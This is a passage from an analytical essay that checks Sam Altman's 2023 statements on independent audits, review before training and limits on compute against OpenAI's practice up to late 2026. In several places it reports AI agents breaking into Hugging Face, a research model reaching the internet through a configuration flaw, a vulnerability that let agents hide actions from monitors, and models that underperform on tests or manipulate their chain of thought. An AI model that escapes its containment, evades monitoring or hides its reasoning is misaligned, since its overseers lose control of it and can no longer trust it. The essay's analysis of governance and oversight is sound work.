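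ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better than the beta in structure and in its treatment of models that might act against their developers. But it judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. An auditor would therefore have no stated level of assurance to check against.

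### What outside testers could see and say

OpenAI's practice and its written policy have not changed together. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's fullest account of the practice, describes three kinds of work: evaluations that outside groups run with their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which specialists try out a model and answer a survey about it. OpenAI calls all three "assessment".

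OpenAI told the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, that red-teamers had used several versions of GPT-4o over several months before its release. The company's report, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, also mentions tests of a later model, o1. Apollo Research tested it for scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share), and METR, the successor to ARC's evaluation team, tested how well it could work alone and do AI research.

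The time available for evaluation seems to have varied widely. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, where they had once had months. The report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has never committed to a minimum period. A short deadline matters more for an audit than for a test, because a tester can report what the model did in three days, but an auditor who hasn't finished can't say that a company's report is accurate.

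By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, access had improved in other respects. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model and some of its own results. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology could test the model with and without its safeguards, which is necessary to find out what it can do if someone bypasses them. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI said this let them spot cases of a model deliberately underperforming in a test, which its answers alone might not have revealed.

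The closest thing to the audit described in the beta framework was a review that OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, a model it released in the same month for anyone to download and modify. To find out how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to do harm, OpenAI trained versions to be as harmful as possible and measured whether they reached the framework's High level in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to repeat this work, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its test records and the details of its method over several weeks and asked them to identify problems. It changed the process in response, published a list of the recommendations it had accepted, and explained why it had rejected the rest.

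The gpt-oss review was more or less what the beta framework meant by "reviewing methodology to ensure soundness", and it took place four months after OpenAI had deleted those words. It suggests that the shortage of qualified auditors could be overcome, at least for a review of methods. It also shows the weakness of relying on practice, because OpenAI chose to do the review and no policy obliged it to do the same for GPT-5 or anything later.

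Outside testing differs most from an audit in its contracts. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which OpenAI says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, "confidential information" includes the tester's own work and anything produced by an unreleased OpenAI model. Under those terms, a group that concluded before a launch that the model was unsafe could not tell the public without OpenAI's written consent.

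OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Payment by itself is not a strong reason to doubt their independence, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But those accountants work to standards the company didn't write, and the company can't lawfully stop them from giving an unfavourable opinion.

METR and Apollo have published their own reports on OpenAI's models, so the right of approval has not stopped them from publishing altogether, but an outsider can't know what an unapproved report would have contained.

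### Embedded assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. They examined OpenAI's own conduct and systems more deeply than a test of a finished model does, and their report was public, but they were investigating an accident after it happened, and no release depended on their findings.

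The incident changed what OpenAI was willing to promise. Its competitor Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, promising what he called "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas where it wanted outside assessors to work and seven principles for how they should do it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public.

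OpenAI announced the first arrangements, in which four organisations would take part, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length, and they differ a good deal.

A team of six from Apollo is working within OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI says the assessors' work will complement its safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given activity. Testing a company's safety argument claim by claim is much closer to an audit than giving a model a set of tasks.

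METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

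Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. This planned assessment is the part of the programme closest to the subject of Altman's sentence on independent audits before release.

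Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of them. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, and that seems right. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire one day, which makes it a less than ideal client for an assessor.

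The table compares Apollo's assessment, the most audit-like of the four, with earlier cases.

| | ARC's test of GPT-4 (2023) | Outside tests of GPT-5 (2025) | Review for gpt-oss (2025) | Apollo's embedded assessment (from November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certain autonomous actions | Dangerous capabilities and deception | OpenAI's method of estimating the worst misuse | Four claims about subversion by models |
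| Access | Model before release | Early versions, some without safeguards; chain of thought for several groups | Test records and details of the method | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| Standard | None stated | Testers' own methods | The framework's High level | The four claims |
| Independence | Outside nonprofit | Outside groups, under non-disclosure agreements and with pay on offer | Outside reviewers, on the same general terms | Outside group; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
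| Publication | In OpenAI's system card | In the system card, and in testers' reports that OpenAI approved | OpenAI listed the advice it took and refused | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Power to delay a release | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Apollo's terms on publication are better than those in the 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

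Many safety researchers nevertheless thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

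Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside assessors haggling with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, which, according to thezvi, dismissed them ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. But their complaint is consistent with the terms that OpenAI and Apollo themselves published.

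OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot still doesn't meet the pledge, because a four-month term, restricted access to colleagues and no access to the company's messages don't together amount to ordinary employment. OpenAI may not have broken the pledge, though, because it presents the pilot as a first phase. That defence would be much harder to believe if a second phase had the same terms.

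As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments. For the essay, this is the more important gap. The organisations will study models, training and tests, but an auditor of the kind Altman seemed to have in mind would also check whether OpenAI did what its framework required before a particular release.

### What anyone can enforce

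By the end of 2026, OpenAI had made statements about outside scrutiny in half a dozen places, with very different legal weight. Altman's September 2026 pledge is a chief executive's public promise, and the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. The Preparedness Framework is a company policy that leaves final decisions to OpenAI's leadership, and the company can rewrite it, as it did in 2025.

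The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though it sounds weightier. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, it said that they supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Within seven weeks of signing, OpenAI was thus describing the external auditor as "independent assessments", much as "audits" in the essay became "validation" in the Senate testimony in 2023. thezvi also noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but left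 out Altman's more demanding pledge.

California's SB 53 of 2025, the law behind OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so a developer could comply while describing very limited use of third parties.

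The European code behind the same framework, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), is closer to Altman's sentence. Its signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is almost the same as the condition OpenAI put in brackets in 2023. The code, too, covers the evaluation of models and leaves the regulator to check the accuracy of the developer's own reports.

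California sued OpenAI over its broader safety practices in the week of the November announcement. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, the public may learn more about how OpenAI checks its models than it has from any of the voluntary arrangements.

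### The outcome for this statement

OpenAI kept the promise to say more about audits in 2023, narrowly and late. That December, it adopted an altered form of the statement that developers should submit to independent audits before release. It wrote a clause on auditing scorecards but did not tie the audits to releases. It dropped the clause in April 2025 without saying so. In November 2026 it revived part of the idea by giving outsiders inside access to examine some of its safety claims, on terms that it largely controls. No OpenAI release is publicly known to have waited for an independent auditor's report. If the coming revision of the Preparedness Framework required releases to do so, that would be the first full adoption of what Altman wrote.

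## Checking the statement on review before training

After the sentence on audits before release, Altman wrote that it might become important "at some point" to get "independent review before starting to train future systems". Such a review could let outsiders object before a model exists. He also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. OpenAI has done a good deal about stopping runs but very little to let outsiders review them in advance.

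### What a reviewer could check in advance

Before a training run starts, developers can use the planned compute and results from smaller runs to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. They can also show a reviewer how they will protect the model from theft, what it will be able to access during training, and which results would make them stop the run.

The forecast deserves the least trust. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) described the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. A reviewer would therefore do better to ask what the developer will do if the model turns out stronger than expected: how often it will test the model during training, who can halt the run, and how quickly.

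Security is easier to check, and a reviewer can test it without the new model. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI set teams of existing AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration of its own services, and used them to reach the live internet. A reviewer who had only read the security plan would probably have missed all of these problems.

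Reviewers may also have more to examine than the phrase "before starting to train" suggests. Developers usually pretrain a base model on large amounts of text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, and they can put one base model through several reinforcement learning runs. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to use the same base model for later models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A reviewer could study the base model and the results of earlier runs before a new reinforcement learning run, but would have only plans and the developer's record to study before pretraining.

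The case for such an early review is that some dangers arise before release, and an audit just before the public release would come too late for them. Someone could steal the model. Agents could attack outside systems during training or testing, as they did in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, so in one respect a model is at its most dangerous before it is finished. Problems can also arise when employees use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff back in.

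### OpenAI's rules on continuing development

The beta Preparedness Framework of December 2023 contained OpenAI's first formal rule on when to stop developing a model. OpenAI (2023) scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with their safeguards in place, and would develop a model further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI could therefore keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release, unless the model's risk remained critical. In cybersecurity, a model could score critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in any software without human help. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate thresholds for release and further training.

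Parts of this rule applied before a training run began. OpenAI committed to act when it forecast a critical score, without waiting for a test to confirm it. It would evaluate models before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. To protect against critical risks, it also said it needed "dependable evidence" that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

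But OpenAI's own people would make all of these judgements. As with audits, the leadership would have the final say unless the board overruled it, and could decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The framework also described a pause in development as a last resort that might be necessary.

The 2025 version replaced the four scores with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI explained on publishing it that a system that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same groups stayed in charge. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the internal advisory group makes recommendations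 and management makes the final decision.

These rules partly meet Altman's call for public standards on when to stop a training run. OpenAI published the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its policy. But the standards are OpenAI's own, and it can rewrite them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not rise.

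They don't provide the independent review Altman suggested, because no outsider takes part in the decision. OpenAI was not unusual in this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, which typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. All three developers said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

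### Seoul and the progress report

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came closer to the review before training that Altman had in mind. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to assess a model that early. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The commitments mention independent evaluators as one possible source of results, but don't require a company to consult them before it starts training.

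In February 2025 OpenAI reported its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It restated the rule that only models scoring "high" or below could be developed further, and did not mention outside review before training. The outside checks it listed, such as evaluations of o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes, were of existing models. It also reported that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release, but described no similar power over a training run.

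The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, didn't cover review before training either. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still governed models before deployment.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said the pause was in line with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' abilities advanced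 faster than its ability to make them safe.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI planned smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A review before training likewise requires the developer to produce evidence before going ahead. In this case, however, OpenAI chose the standard, gathered the evidence and judged it itself.

Astra also showed how much the rule on Critical models leaves to the company's judgment. OpenAI continued some training and evaluations that met the new security requirements, and kept many others paused until staff could move them to safer environments. The 2025 framework allowed this if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, or if a model that "may" be Critical did not yet count as Critical. Either reading is defensible, but an independent reviewer would have had to put one of them on record before work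 continued.

OpenAI's August post also contains its most precise public rule for stopping a run. Its monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff in the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI required this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers (running a model rather than training it). This rule answers the essay's call for standards on stopping much more practically than a risk score does, because it specifies who should act, what they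 should do and by when.

In "An Alien Mind" on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went well beyond the company's policy. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he did not think this would be enough. He wanted commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

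Pachocki said he was worried because OpenAI could rely less and less on its main way of checking whether its alignment methods work, which has been to read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI avoids training that reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But he reported that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and had become much more capable without writing any reasoning out. If he is right, a finished model may be harder for an auditor to understand than its predecessors, which is a further reason to set conditions before the training run.

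Three days later OpenAI asked for legislation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), OpenAI wanted the rules to include testing standards and independent assessments. In another September post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI supported international standards that would define what counts as good evidence of safety and how rigorous safeguards must be. In none of these requests did OpenAI clearly ask for independent assessment before a training run. It did now want some of the public standards Altman had called important in 2023, and wanted them to bind its competitors as well.

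The second pause began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October. It said it had tested its security, fixed the problems it found, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. OpenAI now considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access, and it enforces this by cutting the entire computing cluster off from the internet.

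No outside body is publicly known to have approved the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One of the vulnerabilities they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The review is fairly good evidence that outsiders can find problems the company has missed. But OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the findings came out, so its practice is far from a review that a developer must pass before training.

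### Safety cases and who reviews them

At the end of September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published its first guidelines for making a safety case for a training run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and define them as arguments for deploying a system. Developers can also use the method for the earlier decision to develop a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers both decisions and counts training as part of development.

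A developer might argue that a training run won't cause serious harm because the model is unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, couldn't get out of its environment if it tried, and would set off an alarm that stops the run in time. The developer would then have to support each claim with evidence and explain what would happen if one of them failed. OpenAI's guidelines follow much the same plan. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures for alignment, containment and monitoring. These include checks for tasks that reward cheating, attempts to break out of the training environment using versions of the model saved partway through the run, and records that neither staff nor agents can alter. OpenAI also proposed to track whether models recognise when someone is testing them, with thresholds that would block a run.

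The reviewers are OpenAI's own managers. In thezvi's summary, the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, with dissenting views sought beforehand and public disclosure afterwards. thezvi thought the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also have required agreement from the board and members of the technical staff. Pachocki, the Chief Scientist, had called for outside enforcement three weeks earlier. His argument implies that an auditor or a government should be able to stop training runs he would approve under the guidelines.

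Three internal approvals are better than one, especially if the Head of Safety can refuse. But all three approvers work for a company that falls behind its rivals whenever a training run is late. A nuclear operator typically has to satisfy a regulator who doesn't share the operator's interest in avoiding delays. OpenAI compared its safety cases with those for nuclear power and aviation, and admitted that its own could not yet be as rigorous because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody can fully predict. That is a fair explanation for weak evidence, but it doesn't affect who should judge that evidence and, if anything, makes a disinterested judge more useful.

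The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, so they left out pretraining, where the training of a new base model starts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. It said that models pass through three stages from research to public release, and that it required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. Training belongs to the first stage, so this review comes after a model has been trained and before employees use it for practical work. OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is the closest to an outside reviewer in this arrangement, but it belongs to the nonprofit that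 controls OpenAI, and under this wording OpenAI does not have to consult it before a training run.

The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced that month will examine models during training. OpenAI described their work as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi). They could become the independent reviewers that the guidelines lack, but their published terms don't give them the power to delay a training run.

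Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a stronger check in September, when he asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry, and thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, which may produce a standard for the industry. Until a court or a standards body acts, nobody outside OpenAI can require it to submit a safety case for outside review.

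### Whether "at some point" has arrived

OpenAI has never announced that the time for independent review before training has come, but in its 2026 statements it described nearly every reason such a review would be important. In August the company wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. It stopped training twice because it was not satisfied with its safeguards. Its chief scientist called for safety bars that outsiders could enforce.

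News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. This is the closest Altman has come to repeating his 2023 sentence, and this time he did not put it off to an unspecified future. But the two did not settle who would check the developers' evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play.

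A defender of OpenAI could reply that the statement set no deadline. Altman wrote "at some point" and "may", so a critic who says the point was August 2026 has invented a date. This is a valid defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because Altman had only given an opinion.

The reply doesn't show that the point can't have arrived. Someone who says he should see a doctor about his cough at some point hasn't named a day, and for a while reasonable people could disagree about whether he has waited too long. Once he is coughing blood and has twice stayed home from work because of it, they would agree that he has. Vague conditions still have clear cases. If they didn't, Altman's sentence would have had no content, and OpenAI could never claim credit for acting on it.

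OpenAI could make a stronger argument by accepting that training has become dangerous but denying that outside review is the remedy. On this view, the failures of 2026 were mostly faults in software and configuration, which its own engineers are best placed to find, and a reviewer with a few weeks and limited access would add delay without much safety. OpenAI's own agents did find many of the flaws, which partly supports this view, but METR and Redwood found others. Reviewers also contribute more than technical skill. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead, and in September Pachocki named auditors and governments as suitable enforcers of that decision.

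Judging by what OpenAI published, the point Altman wrote about had therefore arrived by September 2026 at the latest. Critics who place it earlier have less evidence. In 2024 or 2025, OpenAI had not reported serious harm from a training run and could plausibly have said that review before training was still premature.

Astral Codex Ten criticized this kind of wording in 2023 by comparing OpenAI to an ExxonMobil that promises to take every precaution in the future, "when climate change starts to be a real threat". Such a promise gets the company credit for caution immediately and leaves it the right to decide when the caution begins. OpenAI deserves some credit for not using that right to deny the danger. It reported its own failures and stopped its own runs, at some cost. It has used the right more narrowly, treating the danger as a reason for stricter internal control and for laws that apply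 to everyone, while continuing to approve its own training.

### The outcome for this statement

"Planning for AGI and Beyond" called for public standards on when to stop a training run, and OpenAI adopted this in altered form. It has published company rules on when to stop since December 2023 and added one with a time limit in August 2026, but no standard yet binds the whole field.

As far as anyone could show, nothing triggered the need for independent review before training until the summer of 2026. Pachocki revived the idea that September as a proposal for all developers. OpenAI itself has adopted only an altered version, in which its own managers review the case for a reinforcement learning run. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never promised independent review, but its conduct has been inconsistent with Altman's opinion since the autumn of 2026, when it resumed training its most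 capable models without any publicly known outside approval.

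## Checking the statement on limiting the growth of compute

In the sentence that raises independent review before training, Altman also says it may be important "at some point" for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. Such a limit would slow every developer that accepted it, even if nobody had found fault with a particular run, whereas a reviewer can only object to one run at a time.

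OpenAI proposed an agreement, so it did not go against the proposal by not slowing down on its own. The proposal also covers only compute "used for creating new models", not the chips that answer users' questions. A company could build data centres as fast as it liked and still keep to the limit if it used the extra capacity to serve customers. Spending on chips and data centres is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI than it first appears.

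Altman didn't say what counts as creating a model. Developers run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and they often use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for fixed caps on AI systems, covers both cases. It adds the compute that went into the larger model to the smaller model's total, but it doesn't require developers to count trial models they discard. An agreement on growth would need similar rules, or developers would move their work into whatever category it left out.

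### What a limit would have changed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold rise in 28 months, so the compute used to train the largest models grew roughly fourfold a year.

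If the leading developers had agreed in March 2023 to no more than one doubling of training compute a year, the largest run permitted by July 2025 would have used about five times GPT-4's compute (2^2.33). That is about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Growing from GPT-4's compute to 10²⁷ FLOP takes a little under three years at fourfold a year, and more than five and a half at one doubling a year. In this example, the agreement would have given everyone nearly three extra years before models of that size appeared.

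The example compares models from two companies, which is the right comparison for an agreement that covers the whole frontier. But Musk did not announce xAI until July 2023, so an agreement among the most advanced developers of February 2023 would not have included the company that later trained Grok 4. The signatories would have needed some way to add new developers.

Another difficulty is that compute limits slow progress only to the extent that progress comes from using more compute, and developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI could have made that step under even the strictest limit on growth.

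All these figures are outside estimates. OpenAI withheld the training compute from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. To keep an agreement limiting the growth of compute, developers would have to disclose their training compute to each other or to a trusted third party.

### The problem of unused chips

A limit on growth fits the essay's case for a gradual transition, because it makes the steps between models smaller. But the best argument against a limit also comes from the essay, in Altman's note on timing. He warned of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power, and a limit on training compute could create one. If the world's stock of AI chips grew fourfold a year while training runs only doubled, the ratio of the largest possible run to the largest permitted one would be eight times higher after three years. Anyone who broke the agreement could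 use the spare capacity at once, and so could everyone if the agreement lapsed. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production as well, but Altman did not suggest that.

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted the note, because if it is dangerous for abundant compute to be available when AGI arrives, raising enormous sums to make more of it adds to the danger. Lovely predicted that Altman would not get $7 trillion, but pointed out that even one per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

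Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* defended Altman. One, who works on AI chips, argued that the danger comes from idle chips. If developers use every new chip straight away, he said, they see what somewhat larger models do before they build much larger ones, so growth stays continuous. He added that the new chips would be specialised for today's kind of model and might not run a radically different one. Another thought that holding training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade would make it very easy for a rogue developer to leap ahead of everyone else.

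The point about idle capacity is a good one, but it doesn't answer Lovely's objection to the chip plan. If someone discovers a much better training method, the developer can move chips to it from their current work, and the more chips there are, the further the developer can go before anyone has time to react. Specialisation would protect against this only if the new method needed different hardware.

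OpenAI's own figures suggest that it can move chips between uses quickly. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An increase in the chips assigned to other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These models probably have similar designs, so the figures don't refute the point about specialised hardware, but they do show that a company can restrict one activity and leave its total use of compute almost unchanged.

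Lovely ended by asking whether Altman had changed his mind about overhangs. A change of mind would be reasonable, since the overhang argument rests on guesses about how AI will develop, but Altman has not clearly said he had one.

### From a limit on compute to the purchase of compute

OpenAI returned to the idea of a limit three months after the essay. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested that developers could agree on a yearly maximum for "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier". This proposal is stricter than a limit on compute, because developers could not escape it by finding more efficient methods. It is also vaguer, because developers would have to agree on how to measure capability, and the post offered no measure.

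OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" also suggests that the world will eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI, with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The post says that tracking compute and energy use could help make this practical, and that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules the agency might later impose.

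The yearly limit was one of two examples the post gave of how developers might coordinate. In the other, major governments would set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join. OpenAI discussed these as options and did not commit to proposing either to its competitors. The post also says that trying to stop superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime.

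The limit did not become part of OpenAI's formal policy. The beta Preparedness Framework treated growth in compute as a reason to test a model again, but neither version of the framework sets a maximum. This is partly because the framework governs OpenAI's own actions, while Altman's idea needed other companies to agree. Still, OpenAI could have committed in the framework to seek such an agreement, or to join one if its main competitors did.

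Meanwhile, OpenAI was buying enormous amounts of compute. In January 2025, it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Lovely later wrote on his article's LessWrong page that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals during 2025. Both figures describe plans and contracts that run for years and include chips for serving users as well as for training, so they don't measure how fast OpenAI's training runs grew.

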